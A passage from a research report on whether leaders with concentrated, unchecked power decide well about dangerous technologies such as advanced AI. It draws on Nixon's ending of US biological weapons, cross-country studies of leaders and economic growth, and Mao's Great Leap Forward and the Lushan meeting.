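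In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss can break up by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Likewise, when an inner circle is planning something dangerous, outsiders may be safer if one of its members can stop it.

### Nixon and biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme by his own order, without needing a vote in Congress. On 25 November 1969, he announced that the country would renounce lethal biological agents and all other methods of biological warfare, limit its research to defence, and dispose of its stocks. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, says that such weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable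 consequences". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the ability to make the weapons, so a committee that gave them a veto would probably have kept the programme going.

But other officials helped start the process that led to Nixon's decision. According to documents listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the programmes, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended that Nixon approve a full study. The State and Defense Departments, the arms control agency, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies spent more than six months on the review, the first of its kind in over 15 years. Outside scientists contributed through the President's Science Advisory Committee, and the National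 Security Council considered the findings before Nixon announced his decision.

Congress and the public had also been asking questions. A paper quoted in a CBW Events chronology complained that since 1964 the government had scattered research funds through the defence budget under uninformative descriptions, so outsiders could not tell how much it was spending. The paper credited a congressman, Richard McCarthy, with raising major policy questions. In 1968, a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep, which drew attention to biological as well as chemical weapons.

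Nixon's reasons were probably less noble than his statement suggests. The article *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects fear of global plagues as an explanation, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. It argues that Nixon more plausibly feared that poorer countries might acquire cheap biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States had a large nuclear arsenal and lost little by giving up a weapon that its enemies could copy. Pausing AI would be harder, since governments and companies expect a great deal from AI.

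The order has lasted. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger told a committee of senior officials to review the remaining research every year and report to the president. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then, and governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Nixon resigned in August 1974, and the Senate approved the convention that December. His successor, Gerald Ford, ratified it a month later, and no president since has abandoned it.

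Nixon, who had the power to overrule the military, stopped a dangerous programme. Institutions informed his decision and kept it in force after he left office. The case is good evidence that authority at the top can produce restraint. It is weaker evidence for personalist rule, because Nixon's career shows that other people could remove him. We can also learn little from it about emergencies, because the review alone took more than half a year.

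Scientists can sometimes restrain themselves without an order from above. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for restarting the work. But that was a small profession with shared norms, and AI companies compete for far more money.

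### A pause that one person can cancel

A ruler who can order a pause alone can also end it alone. Suppose the ruler has a 10% chance each year of changing their mind about a warranted pause. The pause then has a 59% chance of lasting five years. If ending it required three officeholders to agree in the same year, and each independently had a 10% chance of favoring that, the chance would be over 99%.

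Combined with the earlier chances of adopting the pause, this gives a lone ruler a 41% chance of having a pause in force five years later, against 34% for three officeholders who must all agree both to start it and to end it. Most of the ruler's initial two-to-one advantage is gone. The chance is 70% if one person can start the pause and all three must agree to end it. A country with working institutions can set up this arrangement, although a mistaken pause would be just as hard to lift. A personalist ruler cannot set it up, because nobody in the country could enforce it against the ruler. The ruler's pause may also lapse when the ruler dies or loses power.

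Other countries have to decide whether to rely on the pause. Let *c* be the chance that a ruler's pause is genuine and will last. Suppose a rival gains *B* by pausing too if it is, and loses *D* if it is not. Pausing is worthwhile for the rival only when

*c* × *B* > (1 − *c*) × *D*

If a rival would lose three times as much from being deceived as it would gain from a joint pause, it should join only if *c*, the chance that the pause holds, is above 75%. A five-year pause with a 59% chance of lasting falls short, even if everyone trusts the ruler's intentions. The rival would keep building, which would give the ruler a good reason to cancel.

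Biological weapons show how hard it is to check such promises from outside. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement either, although the American renunciation was real.

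Open government helped reveal cheating on the American side. In 1975, a Senate committee disclosed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered it destroyed. A personalist ruler might never learn of such disobedience, and if the ruler had ordered the cheating, no committee could expose it.

Defenders of concentrated authority can fairly reply that democracies break commitments too. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. They can also say that inspectors could check data centres and chips, so nobody would have to trust the ruler's word. Inspections would help considerably, but a ruler can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002. The expulsion did at least warn other governments that something had changed.

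## Do leaders matter more than systems? The cross-country evidence

Both views so far assume that a ruler's judgement changes what a country does. On a third view, a government's capacity, its rivals and bargaining among its ministries matter more, so replacing the ruler would change little. If so, a ruler's mistaken belief about AI is less dangerous than the first view implies, and a wise one is less useful than the second implies.

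### Why a ruler's beliefs might change little

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, depends on trained officials, tax revenue and reliable records. A ruler who believes AI will transform the economy can do little to bring that about in a country with few engineers and frequent power cuts. In a country with large technology companies and good universities, AI will advance even if the ruler has no interest in it, and an outsider could predict both outcomes without knowing either ruler's views.

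Rivalry between states can push leaders with opposite beliefs towards the same decision. Suppose two powers each expect that the first to build advanced AI will gain a military advantage. An enthusiastic leader funds the work, and a leader who fears the technology may fund it too, because stopping alone would leave the rival ahead without removing the danger.

The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg made the best-known argument of this kind about China. In the 1980s they studied how China made energy policy, and found that ministries and provinces bargained over projects instead of just carrying out orders. Many of these bodies had the same rank, so they could not command each other. A ministry that wanted to build a dam had to win over the provinces whose land it would flood. This account became known as "fragmented authoritarianism". If the same is true of AI, an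 order from Xi Jinping to slow down would have to get past officials responsible for industrial growth and provinces that want data centres. Xi has complained that officials do not carry out his orders. But the account describes politics below the top leaders, at a time when those leaders shared power more than they do under Xi.

People may also give leaders too much credit. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) cites research in which people credited leaders with group results that the leaders could not control. It suggests that this habit evolved because mistaking the wind for a predator was safer than mistaking a predator for the wind. People can therefore credit a leader with a boom that world prices did more to cause.

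Researchers can test this view. If it is right, a country's path should change no more when chance suddenly removes its ruler than it does in ordinary years.

### Leaders who died by chance

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested this prediction on economic growth. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would be misleading, because the economy often affects when leaders leave. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken therefore looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of these deaths does not depend on the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have economic causes.

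Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Illness or accident killed 77 of them in office, and 57 of those deaths had enough economic growth data before and after to study. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Some change after a death is bound to happen by luck. In these countries yearly growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so two five-year averages would typically differ by nearly 4 points even if nothing important had changed. Jones and Olken compared the actual changes with this ordinary variation, using the statistic

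*J* = (1/*Z*) × Σ (*after* − *before*)² / (2σ²/*T*)

where *Z* is the number of deaths, σ² is the usual variance of yearly growth in the country concerned, and *T* is the number of years in each average, here five. If leaders make no difference, *J* should be close to 1. It came out at 1.31, so growth changed more after these deaths than luck would explain. A result this large would occur about 6% of the time if leaders did not matter. On a second test, which ranks each change against other changes in the same country's history, the figure was under 2%.

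Jones and Olken calculated from the extra variation that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise be. They also ran the test on dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual, which suggests that the deaths themselves caused the extra variation.

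The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats *J* was 1.62, and a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 points a year. Among 22 democratic leaders *J* was exactly 1. The effect was strongest for the nine autocrats who ruled without a political party, while Jones and Olken could not detect an effect for the 15 who ruled with one. They found a similar contrast between autocrats without a legislature and those with one. These results fit the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals can shape events where institutions do not stand in their way.

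These results count against the idea that rulers hardly matter, at least when the ruler has few constraints, but state capacity also seems to be important. Jones and Olken found no effect in the poorest third of countries, even though 11 of the 15 leaders who died there were autocrats. They speculate that weak or failed states may limit what a leader can do. If so, a ruler's beliefs matter more in a capable state, because it can carry out the ruler's orders. This is relevant to AI because the countries able to build the most advanced systems are not weak states.

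The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain than it looks. The test can detect a leader's influence only if the successor is different. A prime minister's successor usually comes from the same party and may hold similar opinions, so growth could stay the same even if prime ministers have a lot of power. An autocrat's death may also change the political system. Francisco Franco is in the sample, and Spain became a democracy within a few years of his death in 1975. Some of the effect attributed to autocrats may therefore come from the change of system.

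Jones and Olken found that inflation shifted noticeably after autocrats died, but they found no strong evidence of changes in government spending or trade. They also found no unusual change in wars. People who stress rivalry between states would expect this, since a country's enemies stay the same when its leader dies. But wars are rare, so a study of 57 deaths could easily miss an effect.

Jones said in Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* that economists would have granted that leaders had some influence, but "assumed that they wouldn't have much effect". Growth is a demanding test of whether leaders matter, because a leader could change many policies without visibly changing the whole economy.

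### Telling good leaders from lucky ones

Leaders can matter in general even if nobody can tell which ones did. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to growth, using a method for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. They subtracted each year's regional growth, compared each leader with others from the same country, and then moved every estimate towards zero according to how much of it was probably luck.

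In autocracies and countries moving between systems, less than a third of the variation in leaders' growth records reflects the leaders themselves. Yearly growth in these countries varies by about 5 points for reasons unrelated to the leader. Averaged over a six-year term, luck still accounts for about 2 points of variation (5/√6), while the true contributions of different leaders have a standard deviation of only 1.35 points. In simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their years in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5.

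Of the 646 leaders who ruled for at least three years and had complete growth data, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish only 44 from a leader who made no difference to growth. The 44 include Lee Kuan Yew, Park Chung Hee and Idi Amin, the rulers Sah used to show how widely the results of strongman rule can vary. Deng Xiaoping is not among them, because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most other leaders. Sixteen of the 44 were democratic leaders, a larger share than in the full sample.

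This is compatible with Jones and Olken's estimate that leaders differ in quality. Easterly and Pennings build on that estimate and arrive at a similar figure (1.33 points, compared with 1.5), but their results weaken the contrast between systems. Leaders varied more in autocracies (1.35 points) than in established democracies (1.04), but the gap could be due to chance. According to Rizio and Skali, a 2011 study by Easterly found that leaders varied less in autocracies, so the direction of the difference is in some doubt.

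Rizio and Skali studied how often autocrats are good or bad for growth, using data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Some autocrats would preside over booms even if luck alone decided growth, so Rizio and Skali compared the numbers of successful and unsuccessful autocrats with the numbers expected by chance. Successful autocrats were no more common than expected, but unsuccessful ones were significantly more common.

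Rizio and Skali then compared growth before and after each of these autocrats took power. Under the successful ones, growth in the next five or ten years was no different from growth before, so these rulers seem to have inherited their booms. Under the unsuccessful ones, growth fell. This second finding is weaker evidence because Rizio and Skali picked out these rulers for poor growth while they were in power, so a fall from earlier years was likely even if they did nothing wrong. The same selection should have produced an apparent rise under the successful autocrats, so the lack of one is more telling.

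### Whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly

All of this research treats autocracies as one group or divides them only roughly, but Blattman and colleagues compare growth in institutionalised and personalist ones. In raw figures for 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, economies grew by an average of 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. A gap of one point a year compounds to a 64% difference in income over fifty years.

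Raw averages can mislead, because personalist rulers may come to power in countries that were already poor or in trouble. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated the following model, using data on up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010:

*y*(*c*, *t*) = *a* × *A* + *p* × *P* + (income in each of the four previous years, weighted) + country effect + year effect + error

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per person in country *c* and year *t*. *A* is 1 if the country is an autocracy and 0 if it is a democracy, and *P* is 1 if it is a personalist autocracy and 0 otherwise. So *a* is the gap between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and *p* is the further gap between personalist and institutionalised autocracies. The country effect removes fixed differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and recessions. The model includes past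 income because countries often change their form of government in the middle of an economic crisis, and without it the estimated effect of the new government would include the effect of the crisis.

With the measure of personalism that best fits the question, *p* is about −1. In the first year after a country moves from institutionalised to personalist autocracy, its income is about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.7%. The estimate of *a* was never significantly different from zero, so institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies.

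*p* is the effect of personalist rule only if nothing left out of the model causes both the change of regime and the later change in income. A mineral discovery that makes a ruler richer and stronger would break this condition, as would a developing civil war that had not yet reduced income. Blattman and colleagues accept that such estimates need caution. They got broadly similar results when they dropped each country in turn, left out planned economies or allowed for how long the leader had been in power. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

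Blattman and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the gap. With the same measure of personalism, private investment was about 4.5% lower in personalist autocracies and riots were more common, while public investment was about the same. With a different measure, fewer children were in school, more children died young and civil war was more likely. They found no systematic difference in inflation, trade or market reforms with either measure. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's finding that inflation changed when autocrats died. If some autocrats raise inflation and others lower it, individual rulers can matter a great deal without personalist countries having higher inflation on average.

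### Six measures of personalism

Blattman and colleagues ran the model with six measures of personalism, and the results differed widely. Three of the measures were designed specifically for autocracies. Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner record how many offices a ruler holds, whether relatives hold office and how free the ruler is from the party and army. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz made the other two. One sorts whole regimes into types, and the other scores each ruler's hold over the security forces, party and military year by year. The remaining three measures describe checks on any government. They come from Polity and V-Dem, two projects that rate political systems, and from Witold Henisz, who counts the branches of government able to block a policy change.

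| Measure | Gap between personalist and institutionalised autocracies (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation (Gandhi and Sumner) | −0.99 | Yes |
| Regime type (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) | −0.64 | No |
| Yearly personalism score (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) | +0.12 | No |
| Limits on the executive (Polity) | +0.06 | No |
| Presidentialism (V-Dem) | +0.23 | No |
| Veto players (Henisz) | −0.86 | Yes |

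The gap is significant for only two of the six measures. A third, the regime-type measure, comes close and becomes significant with most other sources of income data. The other three show almost no gap or a slight advantage for personalist autocracies. Blattman and colleagues argue that wherever autocracies do worse than democracies, personalist regimes account for it. That follows almost automatically once institutionalised autocracies do about as well as democracies, because any shortfall must then come from the personalist group. The claim is conditional, so it does not establish that personalist regimes always lag.

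The measures give different answers largely because they pick out different countries. Measures of democracy correlate at 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Within autocracies, the six measures of personalism correlate at only 0.12 to 0.46. The power-consolidation measure and the yearly score of Geddes and her colleagues are both meant to track how much power a ruler holds at a given time, but they correlate at only 0.13. One shows a substantial gap and the other shows none.

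The Polity and veto-player measures agree best, at 0.46, but they too lead to opposite conclusions. The veto-player measure is the closest to this report's definition of a veto point, but it counts branches of government, so it can miss a powerful party committee. Three-quarters of autocratic observations score zero on it and count as personalist, which is a very broad definition. The gap under this measure also loses statistical significance when the measure enters the model as a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no category.

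Some measures class Mao's rule as personalist and others as institutionalised, so the same bad year for China's economy counts against personalist rule in one version of the study and against institutionalised autocracy in another. The measures also conflict over Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs, though they broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist. A researcher who used only one measure could report a clear penalty for personalist rule or none, depending on the measure. Blattman and colleagues deserve credit for publishing results for all six.

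The data also end in 2010, two years before Xi took over the Chinese party. The study therefore contains no evidence about his rule, or about how a personalist government performs when it also controls one of the world's largest technology industries.

### A lower average or a wider spread

If personalist rule leads to more errors, the reason could be that personalist rulers do worse on average, or only that their results are more extreme, with more triumphs as well as more disasters. Sah's comparison with investment funds predicts the second.

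*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) finds that growth has been slower on average and more variable in autocracies than in democracies. It uses data on more than 180 countries, some going back to 1789. Measured over decades, income per person grew by an average of 1.0% a year in autocracies and 2.4% in democracies, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.1 points. In each group's worst 5% of decades, income shrank by at least 2.7% a year in autocracies, enough to remove about a quarter of it in ten years, and by at least 0.5% a year in democracies.

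Part of the wider spread may come from the countries themselves and not from their political systems. Some countries depend on a single export or have hostile neighbours, and their economies would be erratic under any government. When Knutsen compared countries with one another, yearly growth was clearly more erratic in autocracies. When he compared each country only with itself at other times, the difference halved. It was no longer statistically significant on a simple division into autocracies and democracies, though it remained so on a finer scale. This partly supports the third view.

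Less is known about personalist regimes. Knutsen found that they grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than autocracies with a single ruling party, which is similar to Blattman and colleagues' main estimate. The two results are not fully independent, since his categories extend the regime types of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, and he regards his findings as a starting point. Personalist regimes therefore probably grow more slowly on average, but the result depends on how researchers define personalism. Blattman and colleagues also found that growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so wide variation does not distinguish personalist rule from other autocratic rule. The best evidence that the two differ in this respect is Jones and Olken's result for autocrats without a party, which is based on only nine deaths.

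Knutsen found that autocracies with better-organised parties grew faster, but those whose legislatures could hold the ruler to account more effectively grew slightly more slowly, if anything. The second result is awkward for people who want more checks on rulers. Jones and Olken found that autocrats with a legislature had less effect on growth than those without one. The two findings are compatible if a legislature stops both good and bad policies, making growth less extreme without raising it on average.

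Capable officials might do better. Knutsen cites his earlier finding that state capacity raised growth much more in autocracies than in democracies. One explanation is that officials who follow rules limit what a ruler can do on a whim. But capable officials can also carry out a ruler's mistakes more efficiently, so state capacity may help or harm, depending on whether officials are loyal to the rules or to the ruler.

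### Growth as a guide to one rare decision

A decision to train or release a dangerous AI system is a single act, whereas economic growth results from thousands of decisions, most of them made by people outside government. A ruler might protect property, build good schools and still be wrong about whether an AI system is safe. The causes that Blattman and colleagues identified, such as low private investment and more riots, are weak evidence of how well a ruler judges new technology. Investors who fear that a ruler will seize their factories will keep their money out of the country even if the ruler understands engineering well.

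Easterly and Pennings put Nixon among the 18 leaders with a clearly negative effect on growth, partly because Europe's economies were growing so fast at the time. Nixon also ended the American biological weapons programme, a decision his growth record would not have helped anyone predict.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. If personalist rulers made one extra catastrophic technology decision per century, and each one destroyed a fifth of the country's income, average growth would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Blattman and colleagues' main estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 points in either direction, so their study could not detect an effect this small. Adding more countries would help, but no number of countries would reveal a danger that none has yet experienced.

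Easterly and Pennings cite research using satellite measurements of night-time light to show that autocracies, the countries that matter most here, overstate their growth. When they switched to other sources of growth data, the list of leaders who stood out often changed. They also acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to leaders such as Deng and Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently, because it measures growth only during a leader's time in office. A decision about AI could likewise have most of its consequences after the leader has gone.

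Growth is a weak proxy, and this counts against the third view as well. Jones and Olken detected no effect of democratic leaders on growth, but a president or prime minister with emergency powers might still decide alone whether to shut down a dangerous AI system. Conversely, rivalry between states may matter little for ordinary growth but a great deal for AI, where each government watches what the other builds. Cross-country data are good evidence that some unconstrained rulers change their countries' fortunes, and weaker evidence that such rulers do worse on average. The data contain almost no information about how any ruler would respond to a warning that an AI system was about to escape control.

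## The Great Leap Forward

Much more evidence survives about how Mao Zedong responded to warnings during the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialise China at speed. The campaign began in 1958 and depended on two mistaken beliefs about technology. Mao thought that villagers with small furnaces could help double the country's steel output in a year, and that new farming methods would produce so much grain that China could spare land and workers for other things. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

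*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a heated debate in 1956 between Mao and Zhou Enlai, the premier, over how fast China should industrialise. Zhou and Chen Yun, who managed economic planning, wanted a slower pace. In November 1957, Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. At party conferences in 1958 he attacked Zhou and Chen for "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes, and by that summer they could no longer block his plans as they had in 1956. Provincial leaders who urged caution, including Pan Fusheng in Henan, lost their posts, while Ke Qingshi, the party leader in Shanghai, supported Mao and rose to the Politburo.

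### Steel and grain

China made about 5.35 million tons of steel in 1957. *Report on the Work of the Government* (Zhou, 1959) states that the country already produced 86% of the steel products it needed. In *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (Mao, 1959), Mao recalled that he discussed a 1958 target of 6 million tons with Ke Qingshi, sounded out other people, and in June arrived at 10.7 million, twice the previous year's output. The party published the target after a meeting at Beidaihe in August, with four months of the year left.

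Modern mills could not double their output that quickly, so villagers built small furnaces of brick and clay. By Mao's count, ninety million people took part. Sulphur from poor coal makes iron brittle, and the village furnaces had no way to remove it. Some villagers melted down cooking pots and tools to meet their quotas, and the iron they produced was useless. Nobody had worked out how much coal, ore and transport the campaign would need, because the planning bodies had stopped making such estimates. Mao admitted that he was "a complete outsider when it comes to economic construction".

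The government claimed about 11 million tons of steel for 1958, slightly above the target. In August 1959, it acknowledged that native methods had produced about 3 million tons of this, which left about 8 million tons that industry could use. This usable steel came from ordinary mills and was about 50 percent more than in 1957. The village furnaces added almost nothing of value and took people away from the autumn harvest.

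In farming, officials promoted close planting and deep ploughing. Close planting meant sowing seed several times as densely as usual, on the theory, borrowed from Soviet biology, that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. But crowded seedlings compete for light, water and nitrogen, and many die. Deep ploughing was supposed to give roots more room, but it can bring infertile subsoil to the surface, and it took an enormous amount of labour. A few honestly run trial plots would have revealed both problems within a season.

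Qian Xuesen, an American-trained scientist who led China's missile programme, made the promised yields look plausible. In a June 1958 article in China Youth Daily, he estimated how much grain a field could produce from the sunlight falling on it. He assumed that plants could use 30% of the light and turn a fifth of that into food, which gave a yield of about 300 tonnes per hectare (40,000 jin per mu). China's average grain yield in 1957 was about 1.4 tonnes per hectare.

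Qian's assumptions imply that 6% of the sunlight ends up as grain. A good modern crop of eight tonnes per hectare stores roughly 0.25% of the light that reaches the field in a year. He had estimated a theoretical ceiling from energy alone, ignoring water, nutrients and plant physiology, but readers could easily take it for a forecast. By some accounts, Mao doubted the huge yields until he heard that Qian thought them possible. The article's influence is hard to judge because Mao already wanted to believe in the yields. But Qian was an expert on rockets, so his support was not an independent check on a claim about rice.

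Leaders' expectation of a grain surplus helped cause the shortage. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao and other leaders worried about what to do with the extra grain, and in 1958 Mao proposed sowing a smaller area to rest the soil. The area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million workers, a fifth of the farm labour force, also left farming between 1957 and 1958 for industry and other work. The harvest fell by 15% in 1959 and fell again in 1960.

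### How officials enlarged the campaign

Mao himself gave an example of amplification. When he visited Shandong, a reporter asked him whether people's communes, which merged many villages into one collective, were good. He said they were, and a newspaper published the remark. He also told his colleagues that some 3,000 officials a day had visited a model commune in Henan over three months that summer. The party endorsed communes in August at his suggestion. Kasahara and Li (2017), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, report that by the end of 1958 China had 24,000 communes averaging 5,000 households each, and that membership was compulsory.

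Provincial and local officials also competed with one another by exaggerating their harvests. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, about eleven times the average yield for grain. By September, officials in Qinghai were claiming 8,585 jin of wheat per mu, and others in Guangdong 60,437 jin of rice. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that exaggerated their total output for the year, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. In November, a vice-premier allowed for exaggeration and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons, a figure he considered cautious. The true figure was about 200 million. Jones and Poleman (1962), working from abroad, called the official figures for 1958 and 1959 "patently inflated", but anyone in China who corrected them in public risked being accused of rightism.

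James Kung and Shuo Chen tried to test whether ambition explains why some provincial leaders went further than others. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) summarises their idea, which depends on the party's ranks. The Politburo, at the top, had about twenty members, most of them veterans of the Long March or the early party. Below it were the full members of the Central Committee, then the alternate members. Full members had little hope of reaching the Politburo, so extra zeal would gain them little. Alternate members could hope for full membership, which brought much greater status and privileges. If ambition drove the excesses, alternate members should have taken more grain from the peasants in their provinces than full members did.

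*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) reported that the excess procurement ratio, a measure of how much grain a province took beyond what was normal, was about 3% higher in provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee than in those led by full members. This difference was associated with about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people, and Kung and Chen calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate. The national death rate rose by about 13 per thousand between 1958 and 1960, so the estimated effect of rank was modest even on their own figures.

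Alternate members might have differed from full members in other ways, such as age or revolutionary background. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, therefore compared leaders just above and just below the line between the two ranks, who should have been alike in most other respects. The procurement gap between these leaders was three times the average gap between all full and alternate members. Kung suggests that this may be why Mao promoted a few lower-ranked radicals just before the Leap, to encourage full members who had little else to gain. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

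These numbers are not safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the 2011 article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including wrongly compiled indicators and inaccurate descriptions of the statistical models. The original data are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the analysis. The 2014 article may be better evidence, but it comes from one of the same two researchers. Officials' competition to please Mao is well documented, but the number of deaths it caused is not.

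### The Lushan meeting

By the spring of 1959, the party was retreating. Gluckstein (1960) dated a "Great Retreat" from March or April. Mao had ordered communes to return pigs, vegetables and other property that officials had seized from villages. In late April, he wrote to officials at every level down to the production team, telling them to ignore infeasible crop targets from above and to let farmers decide how densely to plant. Chen Yun gave a talk on setting realistic steel targets on 11 May and wrote to Mao about them on 15 May (*Selected Works*, 2020). In June, the leadership cut the 1959 steel target from 18 million tons to 13 million.

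The leaders met in July at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi. A participant whose recollections appear in Time's *No Dissent* expected the Central Committee to correct the radical policies at the meeting. On 14 July, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Leap's excesses, the widespread false reporting and other shortcomings (Peng, 1959). According to Fan and colleagues, the letter did not mention famine. Mao circulated it among the top leaders.

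Mao replied in a speech on 23 July. He accepted blame for the steel campaign, saying, "The chaos caused was on a grand scale and I take responsibility." He also said he disagreed with the idea that nobody could contradict the chairman. But he called the Leap only a partial failure and said that some critics were "thirty kilometres away from the rightists". He warned that if the army would not follow him, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. The shortages he discussed were of vegetables, soap and hair-grips, at a time when peasants were starving to death.

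The Central Committee met formally from 2 to 16 August and condemned Peng and his supporters as an anti-party clique. Peng lost his place in the leadership but kept his seat on the Central Committee, according to an editor's note to Mao's *On Inner-Party Struggle*. On 9 September, he sent Mao a self-criticism thanking him for his patience. A CIA study described the meeting as the first open attack on Mao's leadership and programmes since 1935.

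Peng's military command probably made his criticism look more dangerous than the same words from an economist. In January 1962, Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, told a conference of officials that much of Peng's letter was factually correct. He still defended the purge, saying Peng had plotted to take over the party and had foreign connections. In the conference record translated in *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990), Mao interrupts to make the accusation worse. Schoenhals and Stone find too little evidence for the charge of foreign subversion and cite a historian who judged Peng almost certainly innocent of colluding with a foreign power.

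Liu also complained that Peng had attended four earlier conferences without raising his objections, and Mao, in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, made a similar complaint about the critics in general. But everyone at those conferences knew what had happened to Zhou and Chen in 1958. People with doubts had good reason to wait until Mao seemed willing to listen, and by then a colleague could accuse them of exploiting his difficulties.

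After the Lushan conference, the party hunted for "right opportunists" among officials who had scaled back the Leap, and the retreat from the Leap stopped. More than twenty-three million rural workers moved to the cities during 1959 and 1960. Officials who knew what had happened to Peng went on reporting good harvests. The retreat might have gone further if Peng had said nothing, because Mao could then have presented it as his own idea.

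### Whether the criticism could have saved lives

Fan and colleagues put the deaths at about 1 million in 1958, 4 million in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Their total of about 17 million is near the bottom of the range of estimates. By their count, at least seven in ten of the deaths came after the Lushan meeting.

The state collected grain after the autumn harvest, around November, so the leaders at Lushan had about three months to change their plans. Instead, the state took 64 million tons of grain from the 1959 harvest, up from 52 million in 1958 and 46 million in 1957. Most villages ran out of food early in 1960.

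Kasahara and Li estimated how much lower excess deaths in 1960 would have been under different conditions. They used county records of harvests, procurement and deaths to work out how death rates rose as the food left in a county fell. If the state had taken the same share of the 1959 harvest as it took in 1957, excess deaths would have been 61% lower. If the harvest had been as large as in 1957, they would have been 45% lower. Keeping grain exports at their 1957 level would have prevented 15% of the deaths, and having the weather of 1957 would have prevented 10%. These percentages overlap because death rates rise steeply once people are close to starvation, so a person who died because of both a poor harvest and high procurement might have survived if either had been different.

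Applying the 61% figure to the 10 million deaths that Fan and colleagues estimate for 1960 gives about six million lives. This estimate is rough because the two studies use different data. It also assumes that the leaders would have responded to Peng's criticism by taking less grain, which he does not seem to have proposed. But he had criticised the false reports that made high procurement look sustainable. If Mao had accepted this criticism, officials could have corrected their harvest figures before the state began collecting the grain.

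Provincial officials had better information than the central government. They decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages, and Fan and colleagues found that by 1959 they sold back more in provinces where the famine was worse. The central government decided how much grain to move out of each province, and it did not take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. If Mao had rewarded Peng for speaking up, some provincial leaders would probably have reported what they knew.

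If Mao had accepted the criticism made in July 1959, it would probably have saved millions of lives, but it came too late to prevent the famine. Farmers had already sown a smaller area with fewer workers, and several million people had died or were about to. The policy retreat that spring had not stopped grain exports, which reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s.

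### Inflexible planning or one man's belief

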